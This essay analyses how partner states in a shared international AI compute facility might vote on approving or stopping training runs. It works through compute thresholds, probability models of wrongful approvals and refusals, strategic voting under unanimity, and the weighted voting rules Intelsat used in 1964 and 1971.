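# Voting and veto rules for approving workloads in shared international AI compute

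## What would the partners in a shared AI facility be voting on?

A shared international AI facility would be a data centre, or a small group of them, that several states own, pay for and use together. It would hold many thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). A workload is any computing job that a partner submits. Some workloads run a finished AI model to test it or put it to use, which engineers call inference. Others are training runs, which produce a new model or train an existing one further. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, written FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2 four years earlier.

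The most obvious reason to share such machines is to split the large fixed cost of training a model. As Abecassis, Barry and colleagues point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the cost of using AI grows with the number of users in a country, but training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. They project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, though they warn that the method behind such figures is rough. They write for middle-sized economies in a world where the United States has roughly 75 per cent of AI computing power and China has 15. Such a country can rely on foreign systems and risk losing access to them, or limit its use of AI and fall behind.

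Besides sharing the cost, states that distrust each other would join partly to protect themselves, because no single country controls the result of a joint project. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, gives this as a main reason for its proposal, which is modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work.) A partner with a vote also learns what the others want to train and can object before training starts. Forethought lists slower decisions and the difficulty of keeping secrets among many actors as drawbacks. Voting is also limited as a safeguard, because a partner that loses a vote and owns another data centre at home can train its model there, unless the partners have also promised not to train large models elsewhere.

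No such facility exists. Abecassis and colleagues know of no direct precedent for countries jointly developing frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for governing computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. The nearest arrangements are between friendly states. Canada is joining Europe's shared supercomputer network, as TechSpot reported in *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched a joint research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Participating countries plan to give it 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they matched Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, they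 might perform a little over 10^26 FLOP in a year, several times the amount used to train GPT-4. The laboratory's legal body has not yet been approved.

Rival states have so far only talked to each other about AI. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 19 November their presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Four days later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year, at a summit in Barbados whose participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

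### Five kinds of decision

The partners would have to agree on standing rules before deciding whether a particular run may start. These rules would set which workloads may run at all, which tests a developer must pass, and how large a run has to be before it needs a vote. Partners would make such rules rarely, and for runs that nobody has yet proposed. That should make agreement easier, since no partner can be sure whose run a rule will affect. The rules could also be changed later. Forethought's draft treaty, for instance, lets the organisation move its own threshold as people learn more about what models can do.

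Approving a single run is a different sort of choice, because by then everyone knows who stands to gain. Belfield compares it to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, site security and testing plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would have an authority approve training runs beforehand.

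A large training run lasts for months and may change after the partners approve it. Its operators may ask for more chips or different data, or interim tests may reveal a skill that the safety case did not predict. The partners then have to decide whether the old approval still covers the work. The same problem arises when someone trains a finished model further, which can add dangerous abilities with a fraction of the original computing. Koopmanschap and Barten record two answers to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement on AI far better than people at every mental task. It would ban such further training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for a whole run. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, with no fixed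 FLOP threshold.

An order to stop a run is more urgent than any of these. Taking an extra month to approve a run costs money, but a stop order that comes a month late could be useless. Belfield would halt frontier runs that break set standards, such as the duty to notify the authorities in advance. A run that follows every rule and still turns dangerous is a harder case, and the partners need a power to stop it without proving a breach.

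Finally, the partners would vote on budget and membership, including who pays, how much machine time each partner gets, who may join, and how voting shares change when someone does. These decisions matter for safety because partners can use them to bargain over which workloads are approved. A partner that wants more machine time can ask for it in a budget meeting, or it can object to another partner's training run in the hope of being offered more time to drop the objection.

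### Which workloads need a vote

Voting on every job would be impractical, so most published proposals sort training runs by size. Belfield argues for this on the grounds that low-risk runs should not face the scrutiny meant for the largest, and that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year. By that estimate, the partners of a shared facility would vote on a handful of runs a year.

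Scher and colleagues make the clearest proposal for sorting runs by size: runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are forbidden. In a shared facility, staff could schedule the small runs themselves and send the middle group to the partners for approval. The largest runs would be barred unless the partners first changed the standing rules.

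The proposals differ on where to draw the lines. Four of the eight give figures, and their outright bans begin at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Besides the proposal by Scher and colleagues, these are the 2025 proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The choice of threshold would determine whether a ban covers models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

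| Proposal | Licence or monitoring from | Ban above | A new run the size of DeepSeek-R1 | A new run the size of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | banned | banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10^25 | below the limit | banned |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | below both limits | needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | below both limits | needs a licence |

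The proposed thresholds differ partly because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues concede this and set their limits low for that reason. Researchers also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Belfield (2024) described one that rises over time, so that it still covers only a small number of frontier systems. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it has to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less computing. A falling threshold is the sounder choice for partners who want to block dangerous runs, because a rising one lets through models that were once at the frontier, along with equally capable models that now take less computing to train. However, a falling threshold also means that partners have to hold more votes every year.

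Governments use FLOP as a stand-in for capability because they often learn what a model can do only after someone has trained it, as Belfield notes. A limit on training also does not cover inference, so a job that sets thousands of copies of a finished model to work on a cyberattack would fall below every figure in the table. A facility would need some other trigger for these workloads, such as the model involved or the stated purpose.

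Whoever controls the standing rules controls much of what is later approved. A partner could lose every vote on individual runs and still carry out its own, if it had first secured a review threshold high enough that its runs didn't need a vote.

### A model facility and its voting rules

Suppose five partners own a facility. A is the host, the partner whose territory houses the machines, and has 40 per cent of the votes. B has 25 per cent, C has 15, D has 12 and E has 8. This is weighted voting, in which partners hold unequal numbers of votes, usually in proportion to what they contribute or how much compute they use. The alternative is to give each partner one vote.

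A proposal passes when it reaches the threshold, which is the number or share of votes required. A simple majority is anything over half, so A and C, with 55 per cent between them, can pass a proposal. A supermajority is any higher threshold short of unanimity. Two-thirds is a common choice, and A and B, with 65 per cent between them, would fall just short of it. Unanimity requires every partner to agree.

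A veto is one partner's power to block a decision whatever the others want. Under unanimity, all five partners have one. A treaty can also grant a veto to named partners, or one can result from the voting threshold and vote shares without being written into the treaty. At a two-thirds threshold, A effectively has a veto because the other four hold only 60 per cent of the vote.

The default is what happens when no proposal reaches the threshold. Every voting rule has one, even if its drafters didn't think about it. The natural default is that a new run does not start and a run already under way continues. The same threshold can protect the partners under one default and expose them to risk under another.

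A voting rule for a shared facility can fail in three ways. It may let a dangerous run through. It may cause paralysis, leaving harmless and useful work waiting for an agreement that never comes; Abecassis and colleagues ask for "accountability without paralysis". Or it may encourage holdouts, partners that have no objection to a run but withhold their votes until the others pay them. Requiring more partners to consent can reduce the first risk, but it increases the other two because each added partner can block good work or demand payment for letting it proceed.

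### Four test requests

Four cases illustrate these failures. In the first, A asks for a training run that the other four judge dangerous. In the second, D objects to a harmless run that everyone else supports, hoping they will offer it more machine time to drop the objection. In the third, D again objects alone, but this time its scientists have found a real danger that the others have missed. In the fourth, a run becomes dangerous after it has started, and A refuses to stop it although B, C, D and E want it stopped at once.

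| Request | In favour | Against | What a good rule would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The host's dangerous run: start it? | A (40%) | B, C, D, E (60%) | refuse |
| 2. The bargaining objection: start the run? | A, B, C, E (88%) | D (12%) | approve, and pay D nothing |
| 3. The lone warning: start the run? | A, B, C, E (88%) | D (12%) | hold the run back |
| 4. The emergency stop: stop the run? | B, C, D, E (60%) | A (40%) | stop at once |

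In requests 1 and 4 the same partners face each other with the same votes, and what separates the two is the default. To keep the host's dangerous run from starting, the four need only withhold their consent. To stop one that is already running they have to win a vote, and if every decision takes two-thirds, their 60 per cent will not do it. A facility could thus be well protected against a bad beginning and helpless a month later. (A also has the building, and might ignore the result.)

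Requests 2 and 3 are harder, and adjusting thresholds or weights will not help. A, B, C and E vote yes on both and D votes no, so any rule that considers only who voted which way must give both requests the same result. If the threshold is 88 per cent or lower, both runs go ahead, and the partners override a correct warning. If it is higher, or if the treaty gives D a veto by name, neither run goes ahead, and D can collect its machine time. Giving each partner one vote does not help either, since the tally is four to one each time.

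A lone "no" from D is more believable under majority voting than under unanimity, but only because it has no effect. When a lone objection cannot block a run, D gains nothing by faking one, so it would presumably vote yes in request 2 and no in request 3, and the two lists would differ. Once the partners decide to act on a lone objection, even just by delaying the run, D again has a reason to fake one.

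To tell the two requests apart, the partners would need something besides the votes, such as evidence of the danger that someone other than D can check. Asking D for its reasons would not be enough, because a holdout will say that it is worried about safety. But if D is honest and learned of the danger from its intelligence services, it may be unable to show the others how it knows.

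## How many partners should have to agree before a run starts?

When all partners vote honestly, the number required to agree affects how often they approve a dangerous run or block a safe one. The best threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. No threshold can distinguish an honest objection from one made to gain bargaining leverage.

### The two errors in numbers

Suppose that each of the five partners has one vote (unequal votes complicate the sums without changing the principle) and studies every request separately. A partner approves a safe run with probability 0.9. It approves a dangerous one with probability 0.2, because its experts sometimes miss the danger. These figures are illustrative. If p is the probability that one partner approves, the probability that at least k of n partners approve is given by the binomial formula:

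P(at least k approve) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j partners out of n. Under a four-of-five rule, exactly four partners can approve a dangerous run in five different ways, and all five in only one, so the probability of approval is 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 = 0.00672, or 0.67 per cent. The table gives the results for three rules and the number of mistakes in 10,000 requests if 1 per cent of requests are dangerous.

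| Votes needed | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs approved | Dangerous runs passed per 10,000 requests | Safe runs blocked per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% | 5.8 | 85 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 91.9% | 0.67 | 806 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.032% | 59.0% | 0.03 | 4,054 |

To compare the rules, let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, and let R be the cost of a wrongly approved run divided by the cost of a wrongly blocked one. The expected cost of a request, counted in blocked safe runs, is:

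Cost = d × R × P(approve a dangerous run) + (1 − d) × P(block a safe run)

Requiring four of five votes instead of three prevents 5.12 wrong approvals per 10,000 requests but adds about 722 wrong refusals. Four of five is therefore better than a simple majority only if a wrongly approved run does more than about 141 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one (722 / 5.12). Requiring the fifth vote prevents only 0.64 more wrong approvals and adds about 3,248 more wrong refusals, so unanimity is better than four of five only if R, the ratio of those harms, is above about 5,075.

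If blocking a safe run wastes $1 billion, the four-of-five rule is the cheapest of the three when a dangerous run would do between $141 billion and about $5.1 trillion of damage. Anyone who thinks a bad run could kill a large part of humanity will put the damage above that range and, on these numbers, should prefer unanimity, but someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident should not. At five requests a year, unanimity would wrongly block about two safe runs every year, compared with about two every five years under the four-of-five rule.

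The break-even points depend a good deal on the inputs. If 10 per cent of requests are dangerous, they fall to about 13 and 461. If 1 per cent are dangerous but partners approve 40 per cent of dangerous runs instead of 20, the points fall to about 31 and 423. Poor judgement therefore strengthens the case for unanimity, provided partners make their mistakes independently.

### When the judgements are not independent

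The five judges often will not be independent, partly because one of them may also be the applicant. If partner A requests a run and always votes for it, a four-of-five rule requires only three of the other four to agree, and the share of dangerous runs that pass rises from 0.67 to 2.7 per cent. Barring A from voting on its own request would restore the protection only if all four of the others had to agree.

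Errors that all the partners share do more damage than independent ones. All five partners would read the same safety case from the developer, and they might rely on the same tests. Suppose that in 5 per cent of dangerous cases a flaw in the common evaluation makes the run look safe, so that everyone approves it. A simple majority would then pass 10.5 per cent of dangerous runs, four of five would pass 5.6 per cent and unanimity 5.03 per cent. No threshold can get below 5 per cent, because every partner approves the runs that the evaluation wrongly shows to be safe. Improving the evaluation would prevent more dangerous runs than requiring the fifth vote. If a second, separately designed test caught half of the flawed cases, four of five would pass about 3.2 per cent of dangerous runs, compared with 5.03 per cent under unanimity without that test.

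A shared flaw also changes what a unanimous vote means. *When Consensus Acquits*, by the political scientist Torun Dewan, studies a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. In Dewan's model, a powerful outsider may control the judges, who then all convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. A single dissent is almost impossible in a controlled court, so it is a sign that the judges were free to disagree. Once control is likely enough, a unanimous conviction is weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction with one judge against.

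The same reversal occurs in the model facility. If the judges are independent, a unanimous approval is about 1,845 times as likely for a safe run as for a dangerous one, and a four-to-one approval is about 51 times as likely. With the 5 per cent flaw, the unanimous figure drops to 12, while the four-to-one figure is about 54. A four-to-one approval becomes the stronger evidence of safety once the flaw hides more than about 1.1 per cent of dangerous runs. Rejecting every unanimous request would be a poor remedy for five states, since supporters of a run could ask one of their number to vote no. It would be easier to copy the court's custom of having junior judges vote first, before they could defer to their seniors. E could likewise vote before A.

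The opposite problem arises when only one partner can see the danger, as in the lone warning case. If D's scientists are certain the run is dangerous and the other four partners see no sign of it, those four will each approve with probability 0.9, as they would a safe run. A four-of-five rule then passes 66 per cent of such runs, and unanimity passes none. This is a stronger argument for unanimity than anything in the table, but its weight depends on how often only one government would know of a danger. Partners who expect to learn most of what they know from shared tests have less reason to require a fifth vote than partners who expect warnings from their own secret research.

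### Strategic voting under unanimity

So far we have assumed that each partner votes as its own experts advise. Under a unanimity rule, a partner may have reason to vote against that advice, even if it only wants to reach the right answer. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) showed this for juries. It found that a unanimity rule can produce a high probability of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may increase with the size of the jury.

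Suppose approval must be unanimous and D's experts warn against a run. D's vote changes the result only if A, B, C and E all approve, so D should judge the run's safety as if they have. Each honest approval is 4.5 times as likely for a safe run as for a dangerous one (0.9 ÷ 0.2), and four together give a factor of about 410. D's own warning is eight times as likely for a dangerous run as for a safe one (0.8 ÷ 0.1). If there are 99 safe requests for every dangerous one, the odds that the run is safe are 99 × 410 ÷ 8, or about 5,075 to 1. D therefore does best to ignore its own experts and vote yes, unless wrongly approving a run is more than about 5,075 times as harmful as wrongly blocking one.

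Every other partner can reason in the same way, and as more of them do so, their approvals become less informative. This continues until a partner whose experts warn against a run is indifferent between voting yes and no. If wrongly approving a run is 200 times as bad as wrongly blocking one, each partner ends up approving about a third of the runs that its own experts warn against. Unanimity then passes 2.2 per cent of dangerous runs and 70.8 per cent of safe ones. With the same ratio, a partner has no reason to vote against its own judgement when only four of five must agree, so that rule still passes 0.67 per cent of dangerous runs and 91.9 per cent of safe ones, which is better than unanimity on both counts.

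Even within the model, though, unanimity again passes fewer dangerous runs than four of five when a wrongly approved run is about 490 to 5,075 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. Above 5,075 times, unanimity no longer gives a partner any reason to ignore a warning, but four of five starts to give it reason to reject some runs that its own experts approve. Under that rule, its vote is decisive only when three of the other four partners approve and one refuses, and the refusal counts against the run. Strategic voting therefore undermines unanimity most among partners who regard a bad run as harmful but not catastrophic.

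Feddersen and Pesendorfer's basic model also assumes that jurors all want the same outcome, hold equally good and independent private evidence, and vote without first comparing it. A jury that fails to agree simply acquits. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, defended unanimity by allowing jurors to talk before voting and a divided jury to end in a mistrial, after which the defendant can face another trial. Both changes would fit a shared facility. Its partners would discuss a request for weeks, and a developer could improve a rejected run and submit it again. A refusal that costs only a delay gives D less reason to suppress a warning. (Repeated requests carry their own risk: if the partners judged an unchanged dangerous run afresh ten times, four of five would pass it at least once with a probability of 6.5 per cent.)

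Discussion helps less when the partners have different aims, because D cannot be sure that A is reporting all its evidence. Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less well than some people had thought, even among jurors.

One remedy is to separate an ordinary "no" from a veto. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) study a rule that lets each voter choose yes, no or veto, with a proposal passing if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. They show that this rule is Pareto superior to the usual forms of unanimity, meaning it makes some voters better off and none worse off. Under such a rule, D could report a mild doubt without blocking the run, and the others could count that doubt along with their own. D could still veto a run when it was sure of its objection, but the rule would not stop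 D from selling its veto.

### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being outvoted

The calculation above assumes that voting takes no time or effort and that a bad decision harms every partner equally. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock make neither assumption in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962). They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. Being outvoted brings what they call external costs, which fall as more people have to agree, and are zero at unanimity. Reaching agreement brings decision-making costs, which rise with the number required. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

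Reaching agreement gets harder most steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. If a proposal can pass without any particular member, the others can respond to an unreasonable demand by seeking someone else's vote, but under unanimity they need every vote. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. They argue that getting the consent of 80 per cent is much easier than getting everyone's, because a stubborn owner who holds out may fail to find enough allies and so lose any compensation on offer. Requiring four of five partners to agree would set the same 80 per cent threshold. Five partners are a small group, though, and Buchanan and Tullock accept that small groups may reach unanimity with moderate effort.

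Months of negotiation are a reason not to require unanimity, even if the run eventually goes ahead. But a run can be safe in the engineering sense and still harm a partner, for example by giving its rival a military advantage. The two-error calculation leaves out this kind of harm, and a partner that fears it will want a veto however good the safety tests are. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on something close to unanimity where a collective decision could do them severe damage, and to accept less for ordinary public services. That supports a stricter rule for approving large runs than for scheduling small ones.

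Buchanan and Tullock advise sharply divided groups to decide fewer things together, because under any voting rule their members will find it hard to agree and will fear being outvoted. Rival states might follow this advice by limiting the facility to workloads that none of them strongly objects to, although this would leave the most worrying runs to each state's own machines.

Posner and Sykes's *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014) applies a similar trade-off to states. According to Forethought's informal literature review, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), they weigh decision costs against "exploitation costs", the losses of outvoted states. They predict that similar states will accept lower voting thresholds than a mixed group will. They regard every system now in use as unsatisfactory and suggest quadratic voting, in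 which members buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought. A partner with a serious warning could then buy more votes against a run than one with a slight preference. Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too unusual to adopt soon. Among states of unequal wealth, it would also let the richest buy approvals most easily.

Another argument for unanimity concerns obedience. Maggi and Morelli (2003) model organisations in which no outside body enforces decisions and each country follows them only if it wishes to, and find that unanimity is the best system under a wide range of conditions. The argument applies poorly to a shared facility. Under unanimity, every partner has consented to any run that starts, but A has not consented to the refusal of a run it wanted. If A houses the machines, the refusal needs enforcing, and a stricter threshold only produces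 more refusals.

### Which organisations choose unanimity

States' actual choices fit parts of this theory. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) recorded the original voting rules of 266 organisations that states founded between 1944 and 2005. By Forethought's figures, about 45 per cent chose majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. In the paper's statistical model, an organisation with no special features has roughly an even chance of choosing unanimity if it has five founders, about a one in four chance if it has 15, and a chance close to zero if it has more than 40. An organisation that deals with international security is 48 percentage points more likely to choose unanimity. How democratic the founders were has no significant effect.

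A five-member facility for a technology with military uses is therefore the kind of organisation that has tended to choose unanimity. This tendency is much stronger evidence of what states will sign than of what works. The data also don't show how common four-of-five rules are, because Blake and Payton put simple majorities and supermajorities in one category. They record only the rule that each organisation's highest body uses for ordinary policy decisions, so their data don't distinguish organisations that reserve unanimity for a few dangerous matters from those that never use it.

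Many organisations have a formal voting threshold but seldom vote, and look for consensus instead. Blake and Payton argue that the voting rule still matters then, because members who expect to lose a vote have little reason to force one. Forethought cites a survey of people who work at international organisations, in which consensus decision-making was associated with lower ratings for solving problems.

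States that give up a veto may want something in return. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes a study that found veto rights and exit clauses were more common in founding treaties when the founders were unequal in power. Founders who had one of these safeguards had less need of the other. For safety purposes, an exit clause would be a poor substitute for a veto, because a partner that left could still train models at home.

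When money is involved, states tend to avoid equal votes as well as unanimity. In Blake and Payton's model, an organization is 76 percentage points more likely to use weighted voting if it is a bank or fund, and a further 8 points more likely if its founders include a major power. They attribute this to bargaining when the organization is founded, because a state whose contribution the others cannot replace can refuse to join unless it gets more votes. A, which would provide the building and the largest share of the money, could make the same demand.

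## What did Intelsat's weighted votes let its largest member do?

In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, and the United States secured most of the votes. Members owned the satellites jointly and voted in proportion to their expected use of them. Under the founding agreement, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone and block any important one. A new agreement, in force from 1973, ended both powers. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, which on its own would still have been enough to block important decisions, but it also removed the veto by adding another way to pass decisions. A five-partner computing facility could adapt that addition.

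### The interim agreement of 1964

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) put a committee in charge of the system and gave each member votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the construction costs it agreed to pay. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and fifteen other states shared the remaining 18.4. When new members joined, everyone's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17 per cent. The American share therefore could not fall below 83 per cent of 61, or about 50.6 per cent.

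Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives slightly different figures, with a starting share of 60.1 per cent and a minimum of 50.5 per cent. The starting figure must be an error, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is only 49.9. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), also gives the starting share as 61 per cent.

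According to the United States' *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), a paper for the talks on a permanent agreement, the negotiators based the quotas mainly on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968. Those forecasts didn't properly cover other services, or regions that would get modern communications for the first time, and the United States expected a substantial gap between quotas and actual use by 1969. Each member's share of the votes also depended on which calls were counted. Calls within one country counted if they covered more than 2,000 kilometres, and as Forethought points out, this raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

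Ordinary decisions took a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them without an ally. Fourteen listed matters needed more, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the charges for using the system. On these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. If L is the largest member's share, the others can pass a decision against its wishes only when

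100 − L ≥ L + 12.5, which means L ≤ 43.75

The American share could not fall that low, so the United States could veto any of the fourteen matters, although no article of the treaty gave it that power.

The contents of the list mattered as much as the threshold. No country could use the satellites until the committee had approved its earth station, the ground installation that exchanges signals with them. The list included general standards for earth stations but not the approval of individual stations. As the treaty was worded, the United States could therefore decide alone whether a given station could connect, subject to a general promise of access without discrimination.

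### Why 12.5 and 8.5

The European founders held 30.5 per cent between them. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2, a total of 8.5. If only these three supported the United States on a listed matter, it was four points short of the extra 12.5 it needed, so a united Europe could block the decision. But Britain, France and West Germany each had more than four points, so any one of them could give the United States its majority by voting with it.

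On four of the fourteen matters, Europe could block a decision for only 60 days. If the committee had not settled the type of satellite, a budget category, a particular contract or a launch by then, the margin dropped from 12.5 to 8.5. The lower margin applied only to the work needed for the first satellites and for basic global coverage. The votes of Canada, Australia and Japan were just enough for the United States to meet it. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. It still could not act alone, and if Europe stayed united it needed all three, so even Japan's 2 points could decide the matter.

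These sums hold only for the founding quotas. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, the United States could reach 12.5 with support from them, Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European votes. Europe would then have lost its power to block, even though no threshold had changed. The partners in a computing facility would need to redo similar calculations if a sixth state applied to join.

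A voting threshold that falls over time makes sense where delay is the main danger, as it was for a satellite system that the United States wanted in orbit quickly. A shared computing facility could use one for buying chips or approving a repair budget. It would suit training runs poorly, because a host whose run had failed to win approval could wait for the threshold to fall.

The treaty required the committee to seek unanimity before voting. Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous but does not say how many were not. This is weak evidence that the thresholds did not matter. Blake and Payton argue that members who expect to lose a vote seldom force one, so one member could have gotten its way most of the time even when decisions were unanimous.

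### The 1971 agreement: a cap and a way round the veto

For the permanent agreement, the United States proposed capping each member at 50 per cent of the votes and requiring a two-thirds majority for every substantive decision. The final text kept the two-thirds requirement but lowered the cap to 40 per cent. Under either cap, the largest member could not pass a decision alone but could still block one. To remove that veto, the cap would have to be one-third or lower.

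JAXA's *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the voting rules, covers the board of about twenty governors that replaced the committee. Each governor represented one large member or a group of smaller ones, and votes were based on use of the satellites. If a governor's share came to more than 40 per cent, the others divided the excess equally. For example, if the largest of twenty governors was entitled to 52 per cent, each of the others would get about 0.63 of the surplus 12 points. That would increase a 1 per cent vote by nearly two-thirds but a 10 per cent vote by only a sixteenth, so the cap moved power towards the smallest users.

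When the governors could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance could pass in either of two ways:

- by the weighted route, with at least four governors in favour who held at least two-thirds of all the votes on the board;
- by the headcount route, with all the governors but three in favour, however few votes they held.

On a board of twenty, the headcount route required seventeen governors. A member with 40 per cent of the votes could still block the weighted route alone, but to stop a decision that everyone else wanted, it needed three more governors to object too. Three governors with well over half the votes between them could therefore lose to the other seventeen. The weighted route required at least four governors, so two or three heavy users could not run the organisation by themselves.

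The quorum rule also prevented the largest member from blocking a meeting by staying away. A quorum was either a majority of governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors. Procedural decisions needed only a simple majority of governors, with one vote each, and the drafters foresaw arguments about which decisions were procedural. The chairman ruled on such arguments, and two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overturn the ruling. A computing facility would face the same argument if someone described an extra month of training as a scheduling matter.

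Intelsat came closest to approving workloads when it voted on unusual uses of its satellites, since ordinary telephone traffic needed no political vote. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) allowed the satellites to carry specialised services such as navigation, weather observation and direct broadcasting to the public, but excluded military ones. The Assembly of Parties had to authorise specialised services at the planning stage, either one at a time or through general rules. Each state had one vote and two-thirds of those voting had to agree, so a state's share of the traffic gave it no extra say over new kinds of use. With five partners all voting, the same rule would require four votes.

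### Counting decisive votes

In the model facility, a decision passes with two-thirds of the votes or with four of the five partners in favour. Intelsat's headcount route required "all but three" governors, but all but three of five partners would be two, which is far too few, so the natural equivalent is all but one. The adapted rule also drops the minimum of four governors from the weighted route, because four partners would already be enough to pass a decision by headcount.

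The Banzhaf index measures how much this changes each partner's power. A partner is decisive in a combination of partners if that combination can pass a decision with it but not without it. The partner's score is the number of combinations in which it is decisive.

At a two-thirds threshold without the headcount route, nine combinations can pass a decision. A belongs to all nine, because the other four members together hold only 60 per cent, so A's score is 9. In the combination of A, B and E, with 73 per cent, all three are decisive. In A, C, D and E, with 75 per cent, E is not decisive, because A, C and D already have 67 per cent. B scores 5, C and D score 3 each, and E scores 1.

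The only combination the four-of-five route adds is B, C, D and E. Each of the four is decisive in it, so each gains a point. A loses a point because, when all five partners agree, the decision now passes even if A drops out.

| Partner | Share of votes | Score with two-thirds only | Share of total score | Score with four-of-five route added | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 9 | 43% | 8 | 33% |
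| B | 25% | 5 | 24% | 6 | 25% |
| C | 15% | 3 | 14% | 4 | 17% |
| D | 12% | 3 | 14% | 4 | 17% |
| E | 8% | 1 | 5% | 2 | 8% |

C pays for three more points of voting share than D but gets no extra power from them under either rule. E's power doubles, but A's score drops only from 9 to 8, which makes the loss of a veto look trivial. The index gives every combination of votes equal weight, as though the partners tossed coins, but a veto matters only when everybody else is on the other side. The index counts that case as one combination among many, even though it is the one in which the veto serves as an emergency stop.

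### The four requests under Intelsat's rules

The 1964 rule can go through the same test. In the model facility the largest vote plus 12.5 comes to 52.5 per cent.

| Rule | Host's dangerous run | Bargaining objection | Lone warning | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result wanted | refused | approved | held back | stopped |
| Two-thirds of votes | refused | approved | approved | not stopped |
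| Largest vote plus 12.5 | refused | approved | approved | stopped |
| Two-thirds, or four of five partners | refused | approved | approved | stopped |

The 1964 rule does surprisingly well. It gave the United States a veto because the United States held more than 43.75 per cent of the vote, but A holds only 40 per cent, so the other four can stop its run with their 60. The drawback is that A could start a run with one ally, either B or C. Under the adapted 1971 rule, A needs two allies, either B and any other partner or C and D. It would need three if four of the five partners had to agree and there were no weighted route.

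Adding a second route to a voting rule can only make decisions easier to pass. This helps partners who want to stop a run, because they have another way to act against the host, but it also gives an applicant another way to get permission to start one. The partners could keep both routes for stopping a run and require four of the five partners to approve the start of a large one, regardless of their voting weights. The host would then need three other partners to approve its run, whether by mistake or willingly, and D still could not block a harmless run to demand payment.

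D's warning alone would not block the run under any rule in the table. Intelsat's drafters wanted to prevent any one member from blocking a decision alone. They had little reason to regret this, because a member that lost a vote on a contract or a satellite design lost only money or influence. Under the adapted 1971 rule, D could block a run only by persuading A, B, or both C and E. A can block anything with one ally of any size, so even E's 8 per cent would help a host that wanted to obstruct.

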